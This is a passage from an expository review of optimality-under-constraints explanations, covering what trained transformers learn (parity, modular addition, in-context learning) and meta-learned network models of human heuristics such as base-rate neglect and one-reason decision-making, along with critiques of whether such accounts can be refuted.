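*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) offers a possible source for the complexity penalty. It proves that the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can compute a function is proportional to K/log₂ K when K, the length in bits of the shortest program for that function, is large. The logarithm arises because each non-zero weight carries information through its position in a mostly empty table, and that position takes about log₂ K bits to specify. A function that needs a million-bit program would therefore need about 50,000 non-zero weights. If the weight penalty has the right strength, the best network also compresses the data almost as well as the best program could.

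Raventós and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on the weights allowed their transformers to generalise with fewer tasks, which fits this idea. But the transformers also generalised without any such penalty, so the penalty can't be the only cause.

The theorem does not justify the prior in Wurgaft and colleagues' equation. It covers networks that can repeat the same layers as often as necessary, whereas their transformers had a fixed number of layers. It also concerns the best possible weights, not the weights that training finds. The penalty has a different form too, since K/log₂ K eventually exceeds K^β for any β below 1. Musat also found that choosing weights independently at random does not produce a sensible prior over programs. As the networks grow, either networks with small norms become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks produce any output.

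### Simplicity without a penalty

A preference for simple explanations need not come from limited resources. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (*In-Context Occam's Razor*, 2025) trained transformers on sequences in which the next symbol depended on either the last symbol or the last three. A three-symbol rule can ignore the two earlier symbols, so it can fit any sequence at least as well as a one-symbol rule. Yet when a one-symbol rule generated the sequence, the transformers used only the last symbol to predict the next.

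Bayes' rule alone produces this preference. Suppose a coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and ten tosses give five heads. A fair coin produces that exact sequence with probability 1/1,024. Averaged over all biases, the probability is 1/2,772, because most biases make the sequence unlikely. The evidence therefore favours the fair coin by 2.7 to 1, even though the unknown-bias hypothesis includes a bias of exactly one half. After nine heads and one tail, the evidence favours an unknown bias by 9 to 1.

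Deora and colleagues' transformers are thus close to Bayes-optimal for their training data, and their behaviour is not evidence of a resource limit. Wurgaft and colleagues study a different case, in which the generalising predictor has a higher loss on the training tasks. Something other than that loss must explain why a transformer learns that predictor first.

### A race between circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) propose in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that the transformer learns whichever solution forms faster. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a list of Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. One circuit generalised by looking up what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Another identified which chain had produced the sequence and recalled its probabilities. Each strategy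 also had a cruder version that used only how often each state occurred, so these experiments needed four predictors instead of two.

The transformers went straight to memorising when there were fewer than about 94 chains, and generalised first when there were more. According to Gibson and colleagues, adding chains slows memorising but hardly affects how soon the generalising circuit forms. The circuit that predicts better early on then gets a larger share of the gradient, which speeds up its learning further. To test this, they slowed the learning of the generalising circuit without changing the data or the architecture, and the 94-chain threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold.

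The loss–complexity equation does not predict the effect of slowing one circuit, because slowing it changes neither the predictors' losses nor the lengths of their programs. Some runs with 94 chains also formed the generalising circuit early, while others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. The equation gives a single weight for each training time and number of tasks, so near the threshold it can at best describe an average over runs.

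### Whether memorising always wins in the end

According to the equation, a transformer will eventually memorise any list if doing so lowers the loss, though this may take an extremely long time. Raventós and colleagues concluded the opposite for lists above their threshold, where longer training kept bringing the transformers closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a transformer can approach both predictors at once. In their regression experiments with 512 tasks, the transformer approached both, but it approached the memorising predictor faster. Both observations can be correct, and neither shows what would happen with unlimited training. Carroll and colleagues' formula also implies that transformers should always end up memorising, and they list the apparent exception as an open question.

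Gibson and colleagues' results suggest that the architecture limits how many chains a network can memorise. As the number of chains approached about 7,000, the time between generalising and memorising roughly quadrupled each time the distance to that number halved. They attribute this to the part of the network that turns a chain's identity into predictions. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from that part lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. Above such a threshold, some of the excess loss would be part of the capacity gap, and more training could not remove it. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from runs that did eventually memorise, since no finite run can show that a network never will.

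## Whether gradient training reaches the architecture's optimum

Gibson and colleagues could not determine from any finite run whether their transformers had stopped improving for lack of capacity or for lack of training. The same uncertainty affects every explanation based on the architecture's optimum, because each relies on a premise with three parts.

1. The architecture can compute the function that the theorist has identified as optimal.
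2. The loss singles this function out, so that any function with nearly the same loss behaves in nearly the same way.
3. Gradient descent finds it in the number of steps available.

If gradient descent doesn't find the function the theorist predicts, the training gap is large. But the gap can be close to zero and the prediction still wrong if other functions have about the same loss.

Explanations of human thinking need the same premise, with evolution and learning in place of gradient descent. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that, because these processes are limited too, a mind may need heuristics even for choosing its heuristics. Biologists faced this difficulty with foraging animals, whose choices show biases that an optimal forager wouldn't have. Researchers later tried to reconcile the biases with evolution by adding limits on information processing and by looking for mechanisms that work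 well across several environments.

Researchers can retrain a network from a different starting point or for ten times as many steps, which nobody can do with human evolution. If they know the architecture's optimum, they can measure directly how far the trained network falls short of it. Gradient descent also has a narrower task than evolution because it only adjusts weights within a fixed architecture, whereas evolution can change the structure of the brain itself.

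### A case where training provably succeeds

Mahankali and colleagues proved which function is best for one layer of linear attention, but their proof doesn't cover the training process. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that training can reach that function.

This isn't obvious, because the loss isn't shaped like a simple bowl. In the earlier one-dimensional case with ten examples, the step size is the product of two weights, u and v, so the expected squared error is

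1 − 2uv + 1.2u²v².

The error is lowest when uv is 5/6, for instance when both weights are 0.91 or both are −0.91. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are zero and the error is 1. The loss is flat there, so training that reaches that point stops.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Here it changes u in proportion to v(1 − 1.2uv), and v in proportion to u(1 − 1.2uv). If both weights start at 0.1, they grow together until uv reaches 5/6. If they start at 0.1 and −0.1, both shrink to zero, and the layer ends up outputting zero for every input. Only starting points with u = −v fail in this way.

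Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches the lowest possible loss for inputs of any dimension if the weights start small, the two sets of weights start in balance with each other, and every weight that the best solution doesn't use starts at exactly zero. They leave other starting points to future work. The proof also assumes unlimited training prompts.

A layer that has reached the optimum for prompts of ten examples still underestimates slopes by a sixth on average. Its error would be 1/36 even if a new prompt contained unlimited examples and the layer averaged over them.

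For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues showed training reaching the multi-step solutions only by experiment.

### Parities that are easy to compute but slow to learn

In the sparse parity task, the network has to learn which k of the n inputs to multiply. A hidden layer of k ReLU neurons is wide enough to compute the answer, but finding only some of the k inputs during training doesn't improve accuracy. If four inputs matter, a predictor that uses only three of them is right half the time, the same as guessing.

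With 30 bits, there are 27,405 possible sets of four. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 25 examples leave only the right one more than 99.9% of the time. A small amount of data is therefore enough to identify the set, and the difficulty is in finding it. Gradient descent learns from averages over examples, and for sets of k bits out of n, the number of averages needed by any method that relies on noisy ones grows roughly as n^k.

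Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on inputs of n bits (10, 20 or 30), of which only k (two, three or four) mattered. Every kind learned every task within 100,000 steps, by a lenient standard that required only five of 25 runs to succeed at the best of four learning rates. Transformers also learned, but less reliably. The number of steps needed grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k, and the growth became steeper for larger n.

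Accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. A random search would sometimes succeed at once, but none of a million runs finished early, so luck can't explain this pattern. Barak and colleagues proved that in simplified networks the gradient favours the relevant bits from the start, and that this advantage builds up long before it affects the error.

If the number of steps needed to learn a parity of k bits out of n grew exactly as n^k, a parity of ten bits out of 100 would take about 10²⁰ steps, although ten neurons can compute it. Before training reached that many steps, nearly all of the network's error would be training gap.

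*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that, for ReLU networks of width proportional to n, there is always some target that gradient descent can't learn in a number of steps polynomial in n, though most targets may still be easy. The number of steps also depends on how many examples each step uses. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary networks need at least about n^(k−1) steps. It also cites a variant of gradient descent that needs only about log n steps if each step uses roughly n^(k−1) examples.

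*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares what theories allow with what four-layer transformers learn. Transformers are limited to tasks in TC0, which rules out only two of the paper's 19 tasks (assuming a standard conjecture), and the transformers failed at both. They learned only eight of the other 17. Some of the nine other failures may come from limited capacity, since transformers can't do everything in TC0. But the transformers did learn one of these nine tasks, checking whether a graph contains a given edge, when they received feedback on every edge and not just on the final answer.

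Training may also explain Altabaa and colleagues' results on the hopping task, in which each hop leads from the current token to the token that followed its previous occurrence. Their transformers learned two hops only on the shortest inputs and never learned three, whereas Sanford and colleagues' four-layer transformers learned four. Sanford and colleagues trained on 3.2 million sequences that mixed easy and hard cases, while Altabaa and colleagues used at most 65,536 sequences, all with the same number of hops.

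### Functions that depend on every bit

Full parity, in which every bit matters, is harder still. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trace the difficulty to a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For 25-bit inputs, average sensitivity is 25 for full parity, about 4 for a majority vote, and 1 for copying the first bit.

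Attention averages over positions, so changing one bit out of n typically changes the result by only about 1/n. To flip its answer, the transformer has to magnify this difference. It can do so through layer normalisation, which divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation. When the standard deviation is close to zero, the division greatly enlarges small differences. But a slight change to the weights usually makes the standard deviation larger, and the magnification disappears.

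Hahn and Rofin measure the sharpness of a solution by moving the weights a small distance in a random direction and averaging the squared change in the output. They prove that for long inputs, if the transformer is wide enough for its depth, the sharpness is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the input length. For full parity, with outputs of 1 and −1, this lower bound is about 1, the same squared change as if the output had dropped to zero. For a majority vote, the bound shrinks towards zero as inputs get longer.

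They then trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for full parity and was orders of magnitude lower for the other functions. In 39 successful runs on 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. However, they discarded runs that didn't converge, so the results cover the solutions that training found but not how often it found them. The theorem also covers only the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes.

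Altabaa and colleagues provide more direct evidence of failure. On full parity with only eight bits, their transformers' accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1% in five runs, even though there are just 256 possible inputs and the training set contained 65,536 examples. They attribute the failure to optimisation, and suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the right mechanism. But a theorem about very long inputs can't by itself explain a failure at eight bits, especially as some of Hahn and Rofin's transformers learned parity on 25 bits. Unlike Hahn and Rofin's transformers, those of Altabaa and colleagues let each position attend only to earlier ones, a case that Hahn and Rofin's theory doesn't cover.

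In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) ask what share of all weight settings computes a given function. They prove that almost every random setting has long inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Full parity has no such inputs, so the settings that compute it at every length have zero volume. This is a bias of the architecture, since about 37% of all functions of many bits have no such inputs either.

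But zero volume doesn't make a function hard to learn. By the same theorem, the settings that copy the first bit at every length also have zero volume, yet transformers learn to copy it reliably at moderate lengths. In the example with two weights, the best settings form a curve with zero area, and gradient flow still reaches it because settings near the curve are nearly as good. For full parity on long inputs, nearby settings are much worse, and this sharpness seems to explain the difficulty of learning parity better than zero volume does.

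It isn't always known whether the architecture can compute the function. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), whether a one-layer transformer can compute full parity is still an open question. Until it is answered, nobody can tell how much of such a network's error comes from the capacity gap and how much from the training gap.

Full parity becomes much easier when a transformer writes down intermediate results. If it records the parity so far after each bit, every step depends on only two values. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness then stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that fine-tuning can teach a transformer sparse parity when the transformer multiplies bits in pairs over several steps. Generating intermediate tokens can therefore narrow the training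 gap as well as the capacity gap.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Even when training brings the loss close to its minimum, the loss may not determine which algorithm the network uses. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two algorithms in transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Both place the numbers around a circle. The "clock", which Nanda's team had already found, adds the two numbers' angles. The "pizza" takes the midpoint between their positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line's direction gives the answer.

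The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums differ. The pizza's scores equal the clock's multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, where k is the frequency. This factor is small when a and b are nearly opposite. Networks use several circles with different frequencies, which compensates for this. In one pizza network, keeping only one circle gave 32.8% accuracy, and keeping three gave 91.4%.

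Suppose p is 5 and the network uses both frequencies. For 1 + 1, both methods score the right answer 2.5 higher than the closest wrong one. For 3 + 4 and 0 + 2, the gap is still 2.5 for the clock but only 1.12 for the pizza. Both methods always give the right answer, and multiplying the pizza's scores by 2.24 makes its smallest gap equal to the clock's. With large enough weights, the loss is therefore almost the same for both.

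A limit on weight norm could break the tie, as it did when the choice was between waves and a lookup table. But Morwani and colleagues' theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of quadratic neurons. A theorist would need to find the largest margin for these transformers.

The architecture explains part of the choice. The clock has to multiply its two inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention pattern could depend on the input. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza, and those with mostly input-dependent attention learned the clock. In wider networks, the changeover came at a higher share of input-dependent attention. Between the extremes, some networks may combine the two methods. Other solutions were also possible, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers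 that reached perfect accuracy arranged their numbers in circles, and only 6% of those with four layers did.

A theorist can avoid the tie by predicting fewer features of the network. McCracken and colleagues found that the neurons in one of the original pizza networks, like those in a clock network, respond to evenly spaced numbers. For example, neurons with frequency 15 that respond strongly to a number also respond to the numbers four above and four below it, because 59/15 is about 4. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that networks trained on this task tend to produce scores with a common geometry, while the intermediate steps depend on how the waves for the two inputs line up. If so, an optimality explanation might predict the features these networks share but not their intermediate steps.

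### Training as one more constraint

One way to repair the premise is to treat training as a further limit and define the optimum as the lowest-loss function that training can reach with a given number of steps and amount of data. This can produce predictions that don't follow from the architecture alone.

Suppose a network has to predict two labels from 50 random bits, where the first label is the product of two of the bits and the second is the product of five. If learning takes about n^k steps, the first label takes 2,500 steps and the second about 312 million. After a million steps, the network should predict the first label accurately and the second no better than chance. This should hold even if errors on the second label count ten times as much, whereas a network too narrow to learn both labels would favour the more important one. A theorist can predict this from the task and the budget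 alone, although Barak and colleagues' results suggest that estimates from small n would be too optimistic.

Average sensitivity is also useful because a theorist can calculate it without training anything. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random functions of ten bits. The transformers learned functions that were less sensitive than the true ones. Many functions fit the training examples equally well, so theorists can use this bias toward low sensitivity to predict something about new inputs that they can't predict from the training loss.

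Which functions gradient training can reach depends on more than the number of steps. The transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal trained learned to track long sequences of shuffles only when training started with short ones. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers often fail to minimise the loss on complex features when the data also contain a shortcut. Altabaa and colleagues tested 27 designs on checking whether brackets balance, with no limit on nesting. Only one design produced a network that still worked at eight times the training length, and it did so in only one of five runs. All five runs had the same architecture and training budget, so neither can explain why only one succeeded.

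A theorist could account for such cases by adding the order of the examples, the learning rate and finally the random starting weights to the constraints. The only function the network can then reach is the one it actually learned. With no alternatives, that function is optimal for any goal, and the training gap is zero by definition. The assumption of optimality therefore adds nothing to a description of the training.

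A description of how training works can still be a good explanation. Barak and colleagues' analysis of the gradient explains why a network goes through a long plateau before it learns a parity, and no optimum could explain that plateau. Marr similarly explained afterimages by the physical mechanism of vision.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain why some transformers first generalise and then memorise. Their account falls between the two kinds of explanation, because they chose its assumptions about training in advance but fitted the strength of each one.

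## Small trained networks as models of human heuristics

Cognitive scientists also use optimality under limits to explain human thinking. They train a small network on the kind of problem people face and treat the result as a theory of how people solve it. If the network makes the same mistakes as people, those mistakes may come from the best strategy available to a mind with similar limits. How much this explains depends on why the network has the limits it does, since a researcher can make a network any size.

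### Learning to learn

The networks in these theories come from meta-learning, in which training on many related tasks produces a procedure for learning new ones. Training a transformer on one coin after another is an example. In *Meta-learned models of cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) describe a biologist who finds a new species of insect and measures three specimens, at 16, 12 and 15 cm. Suppose the average lengths of species are normally distributed around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' rule then predicts 13.8 cm for the next specimen, slightly below the average of the three measurements, because most species are smaller.

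A network can learn to make this prediction by training on the lengths of one species after another. As with the coins, lowering the log loss brings a large enough, well-trained network close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Nobody has to give the network Bayes' rule or the distribution of species.

Applying Bayes' rule afresh to every problem can take a lot of computation. A meta-learned network does most of its computation during training and then needs only a single pass for each new observation. This is called amortised inference, because it spreads the computation used in training over all later uses. The network's answers are good only for problems like those it trained on, so a theory of this kind has to specify the training tasks as well as the resource limit.

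### Ignoring base rates

In *A theory of learning to infer* (2020), Dasgupta and colleagues applied this approach to judgements of probability. They trained a network to map information about the prior and the evidence to a belief, and varied its number of hidden units, the neurons between input and output. According to *Meta-learned models of cognition*, a network with a single hidden unit reproduced many human biases, including the under-reaction to evidence that Phillips and Edwards had found with urns, and base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how probable something was beforehand.

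A simplified example shows how one limit could produce both biases. Take the earlier urns A and B, with eight and two red balls out of ten. The prior probability of urn A is 0.6 in half the training problems and 0.4 in the other half. The network receives this base rate and the color of one drawn ball, and must estimate the probability of urn A. Suppose it can use only one of these inputs. Ignoring the base rate raises its expected log loss by only 0.02 bits, while ignoring the ball raises it by 0.27 bits. The best small network therefore uses only the ball, and after a red one it gives urn A a probability of 0.8. If a psychologist then tests it with a base rate of 0.1 and a red ball, it still gives 0.8, although the correct answer is 0.31.

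With different training problems, the same network would learn to ignore the evidence. If the urns held six balls of one colour and four of the other, and the base rates were 0.1 or 0.9, ignoring the ball would lose only 0.01 bits of information. The size limit explains why the network ignores something, but what it ignores depends on the training problems. This could reconcile studies in which people neglect base rates with others in which they neglect evidence, but only if the theorist has independent grounds for saying which problems people learned from.

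### Choosing between two options

Psychologists have also proposed heuristics for deciding which of two options is better. A person may rely only on the most important attribute, which is called one-reason decision-making, or weight all the attributes equally. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) set out to derive when each heuristic should occur.

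The idea can be worked out for a contest between two aliens with three attributes. The margin of victory is a weighted sum of the differences between their attributes, plus luck. The weights have sizes of 6, 3 and 2, and luck accounts for 51% of the variation in the margin. If the differences are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a strategy picks the winner with probability

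1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation between the strategy's score and the margin.

Weighting all three attributes means storing three numbers. Relying on one attribute, or adding all three equally, means storing only one number, which records whether a high score is good or bad. The table assumes that the person has already learned these numbers from experience. The person knows in advance either the ranking of the attributes by importance or their directions, meaning that a higher value always helps.

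| Known in advance | Weight all three (three numbers) | Use one attribute (one number) | Add all three equally (one number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 74.7% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| Directions | 74.7% | 62.2% | 71.9% |
| Neither | 74.7% | 62.2% | 61.6% |

Someone who knows how the attributes rank can pick the best one, but adding them all equally fails when some help and others hurt. Knowing only whether each attribute helps or hurts avoids this problem, but the person then has to guess which one to use if they rely on a single attribute.

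Suppose each stored number carries a penalty, measured in percentage points of accuracy. When the ranking is known, using the top two attributes gives 73.4%. Full weighting is therefore best if the penalty is below 1.3 points, two attributes are best between 1.3 and 2.9, a single attribute is best between 2.9 and 20.5, and guessing is best above that. At a penalty of 4 points, the best strategy depends on the available information. It is a single attribute if the ranking is known, equal weights if the directions are known, and full weighting if neither is known.

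### A budget on the network's weights

Binz and colleagues put the price on the network that learns the strategy, not on the strategy itself. Their recurrent network, with 128 hidden units, reads the attributes and outcomes of past contests and estimates how much each attribute matters. During meta-learning it minimises

expected log loss + β × description length.

The description length is roughly the number of bits needed to store the network's weights. To measure it, the researchers gave each weight a range of values instead of a single one. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions needs few bits, and one that can be zero needs almost none. A larger β penalizes each bit more heavily, so the network uses fewer connections.

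The network was trained on contests with four attributes whose weights changed from task to task. With β at 0.01, it learned to rely on one attribute when given the ranking, to weight all attributes about equally when given the directions, and to use varied combinations when given neither. Without the limit (β at zero), it tended towards the heuristics during the first few contests of a task but later combined attributes in more varied ways. The network therefore used the heuristics consistently only when it had both the limit and either the ranking or the directions.

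### Three experiments

The researchers then tested these predictions on students at the University of Marburg. Each student judged 30 series of ten alien contests and learned the right answer after every choice. The weights changed only between series.

| | Ranking known | Directions known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes per alien | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Students | 28 | 24 | 27 |
| Correct choices | 68% | 74% | 72% |
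| Predicted strategy | One attribute | Equal weights | Weighted combination |
| Students best described by the predicted model | 23 | 24 | 22 |

The rival models were random guessing, an approximately Bayesian "ideal observer", a model that switched to whichever strategy had worked best so far, and an ordinary network that learned by gradient descent during the task. In the first two experiments, the researchers initially left the bounded network out of the comparison because its predictions overlapped with those of the heuristics. In the third, the bounded network was the model predicted to fit best. The ideal observer was the best fit for three of the other five students.

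These results are strong evidence that people adapt their strategy to what they know. In earlier studies where information was free, most people combined several attributes, and researchers found little evidence of one-reason decisions. Here the students used a single attribute when that was the right strategy under the theory, even though information about the others was also free.

The evidence for the limit itself is weaker, partly because the ideal observer ignored the information about rankings and directions. A true ideal observer would have used it and done better in the first two experiments. The equal-weights model had a similar problem. It described the students' later choices as well as the bounded network did, but it missed their good first guesses. A version that assumed from the start that higher values help would probably have captured those too.

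The third experiment is a fairer comparison because there was no extra information to ignore. The bounded network clearly outperformed the ideal observer, mainly because it better matched the students' beliefs about whether each attribute helped or hurt. It did no better at matching their beliefs about which attribute mattered more.

### Where the training tasks come from

The network trained for a million steps on contests from the same artificial distribution as those in the experiments. The students had never seen such contests and did not improve from one series to the next, so they must have acquired their strategies beforehand, through evolution or everyday life, where attributes may be distributed quite differently. Critics of rational models, such as Szollosi and Newell, object that the researcher decides in advance how a person represents the environment.

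*Meta-learned models of cognition* presents meta-learning as a way round this objection, because a network needs only examples of tasks, not a formula for their distribution. By contrast, one Bayesian model of how people learn functions required the assumption that people expect 98.8% of functions to be linear, 1.1% quadratic and 0.1% of other kinds. The model worked well, but nobody knows how often such functions occur in real life. A network could instead train on a collection of real decisions.

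Researchers can also draw tasks from people's expectations, as Kumar and colleagues did. In their study, people and networks uncovered red tiles hidden in a seven-by-seven grid. People found the task easier when the tiles followed an abstract rule, but networks found it harder, even when trained only on grids that followed rules. Also training the networks to reproduce people's verbal descriptions of the grids made them behave more like people. Training on suitable tasks therefore does not guarantee human-like behaviour, and a meta-learned theory can fail.

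A language model could supply many more everyday decision problems, but their frequencies would reflect what people write about, which may differ from what they encounter. These problems would still have an advantage over hand-made ones if the researcher generated them without looking at the behaviour to be explained.

The article appeared with commentaries from other researchers, some of whom wanted to widen the theory. One proposed adding emotions and bodily needs, such as energy levels. Bodily needs might make the networks more realistic, but they would also give the theorist more to adjust. Another commentator, Kevin Clark, objected that the theory overlooked paradoxes such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. He preferred a theory based on the mathematics of quantum probability.

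The article acknowledges that meta-learned networks are hard to interpret, that changing an assumption means retraining from scratch, and that training may not find the optimum. The risk of imperfect training matters most for a theory of human limits, because a small network may neglect base rates due to poor training rather than its size. For simple problems, such as the urn example, researchers can check whether training found the optimum by calculating it directly, but the article describes how to check this for complex problems as an open question.

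### Measured limit or adjustable dial

The single hidden unit in Dasgupta and colleagues' network is a modelling choice that makes its behaviour resemble people's. Nobody has measured how many hidden units a person has, and it isn't clear what such a measurement would mean. Binz and colleagues say that β is a free parameter, which they fitted to each student's choices by picking whichever of seven values between 0 and 0.1 worked best.

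Researchers can also choose which resource to limit. *Meta-learned models of cognition* distinguishes the bits needed to store a procedure from the time and memory needed to run it, and describes being able to limit both in a network as an advantage. Limiting both is useful if researchers can measure the two separately, but otherwise it gives them a second free parameter to adjust.

Even so, adjusting β can't make the theory fit every possible result, because β controls only how simple a strategy is, and which simple strategy is best depends on the information available. In the worked example, no penalty on complexity makes equal weighting the best strategy when only the ranking is known, because using the top attribute is just as simple and more accurate. If the students in that experiment had added up the attributes, changing β would probably not have made the theory fit their behavior.

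In the first experiment, fitting β to each student helped the bounded network, which then described 12 of the 28 students better than the one-attribute heuristic did. These 12 had lower fitted values of β, which allowed the network to use more attributes. Greater capacity in these students would explain this pattern, but any model with a setting for how many attributes to use would be expected to produce it too.

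Response times provide a partial check, because Binz and colleagues did not use them to fit β. In all three experiments, students with a higher β tended to answer faster, with rank correlations of about 0.4 in magnitude. This suggests β reflects something real about the students, though not necessarily a limit on storage. A student in a hurry would also answer quickly and consider fewer attributes, whatever their memory capacity.

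The fit was least convincing on the hardest task. Binz and colleagues first ran the third experiment with four attributes, and the students chose correctly only 57% of the time. Nine of the 23 did no better than chance by the researchers' test. The bounded network was the best model for only nine students, so the researchers reported this version in an appendix and ran a simpler one. They attributed these results to cognitive limits, which the theory is meant to describe. A high enough β might account for the poor performance, but it would not explain why these students had less capacity than those who handled four attributes in the other experiments.

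A stricter test would fit β to a person in one environment and use it to predict their choices in another. None of these experiments could do this because each used only one environment. Researchers could also change the resource directly. In a 2003 study by Bröder and Schiffer, 72% of people under heavy working-memory load relied on the best attribute that distinguished the options, compared with 56% of those without the load. This is the direction expected from a tighter budget. Binz and colleagues propose similar experiments for their own model, with people under mental load and patients with impaired memory or attention. If β rose by an amount predicted in advance, it would be much closer to a measured limit.

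## Whether constrained-optimality accounts can be refuted

Binz and colleagues chose β from each student's choices, and theorists have often set other limits the same way. Some critics conclude that no behaviour could show that a mind or a network fails to make the best use of its resources.

### The argument that they can't be

1. A program is optimal under a constraint if no other program that the constraint allows does better.
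2. Any program is optimal under a constraint that allows only that program, because it then has no rivals.
3. All behaviour comes from some program, so any behaviour is optimal under some constraint.
4. When a prediction fails, theorists revise the constraint and derive a new optimum.
5. No observation therefore counts against the claim that a system is optimal under its constraints.

The first three steps are simple logic. Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality allows for a machine that can run only one program. Nobody proposes a constraint that strict, but more plausible constraints can have much the same effect. In the urn example, the draws were red, red, blue, and the correct probability for urn A was 0.8. Suppose someone answers 0.94. A penalty on updating can't explain this, because it only makes people update less. But if the person remembers only the first two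 balls, urn A is 16 times as likely as urn B, and 0.94 is the optimal answer.

The last step doesn't follow once a particular constraint is specified. Saying that some constraint makes the answer optimal is empty, but saying that this person remembers only the first two balls gives a testable prediction. If the balls come out blue, red, red, the first two cancel out and the same person should answer 0.5. An answer of 0.94 would refute the memory explanation. The accounts are refutable in practice only if theorists make specific claims like this one and give them up when they fail.

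### Objections from other researchers

Several researchers raised versions of this problem in 2020, in commentaries printed with Lieder and Griffiths's article. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev objected that researchers who follow the method can keep trying constraints until one fits. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities an experimenter tells them. They may misperceive the probabilities and then decide optimally, or perceive them fairly well and decide badly. Rahnev wanted researchers to measure each person's misperception first and then test a model with no free parameters, which very few papers do.

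Rahnev still considered the method useful. People sprint 60 metres and jog 1,000, so they clearly adapt to their limits, although they probably don't jog at the best possible pace. Measuring how fast their muscles tire would help explain the pace they choose.

Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, complained that nothing restricts what counts as a constraint. Theorists limit time in studies of decisions, the number of variables in studies of reasoning, and the effort of communicating in studies of language. Bates and colleagues would instead use the same constraint everywhere, a limit on how much information a mental representation can carry. They treat visual memory as a message to one's future self. If its capacity is low, people can recall only that a picture showed a boy eating an apple, but if it is high, they can recall the details. Theorists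 could then no longer choose a new resource for each task, though they would still have to find out how large the capacity is.

Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford pointed out further choices that a theorist has to make. The theorist can score performance by the errors on one task or by how much information a response carries about what the person saw. The limit can apply to the number of different signals the brain can send or to the rate at which it sends them. The theorist can also assume that the mind reallocates its resources within seconds or only over much longer periods. These three choices, with two options each, already produce eight theories that count as resource-rational. Ma and Woodford thought that researchers could resolve this problem and did not reject the approach.

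Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus were more hostile, writing, "In the limit, the claim is meaningless," because whatever the brain does is constrained by whatever its architecture is. They also argued that more definite versions are false, because people drive drunk and parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. They added that mnemonic tricks can greatly improve an ordinary memory, so its usual limits can't be inevitable. The theory also, they said, gives little idea why we recognise hundreds of faces from school but forget where we parked three hours ago. The two objections apply to different versions of the theory, since a version that drunk driving counts against is not meaningless.

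Lieder and Griffiths replied that a single lapse is not evidence against resource rationality, which concerns average performance over all the situations a person might meet. This reply follows from the definition of bounded optimality. They also suggested that human memory may be better suited to tasks that mattered during evolution, such as social interaction, than to memorising ten-digit numbers. This second reply gives the theorist more freedom, because nobody knows how often our ancestors needed each kind of memory.

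In another commentary, Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues described an illusion that seems incompatible with Bayesian reasoning. When people lift a 250-gram box alone, it feels heavier than the same box together with two 30-gram boxes. Lieder and Griffiths answered with a simple Bayesian model in which a person estimates volume and density separately, moves each estimate towards what is typical, and multiplies the two.

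This model produces the illusion only under some settings. Suppose the boxes are the same size, a typical object has the volume of two boxes, and a typical density is 170 grams per box. If people shift their density estimates halfway to the typical value and their volume estimates three quarters of the way, the single box seems to weigh 368 grams and the three together 308. If they shift both halfway, the single box seems to weigh 315 grams and the three together 342, so there is no illusion. To test the model, researchers would need to measure separately how precisely people judge volume and density.

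### Measuring the constraints

Lieder and Griffiths had anticipated much of this criticism. They wrote that heuristics are resource-rational only if they are optimal under people's actual constraints, which researchers can in principle measure. For example, neural activity uses so much energy that only about 1% of the brain's neurons can be highly active at once. If researchers have to fit a constraint instead, they should judge the model by how well it predicts phenomena it was not designed for, and then test the constraint itself. Researchers may therefore revise a constraint after a failed prediction, as long as they put the revised constraint to a new test.

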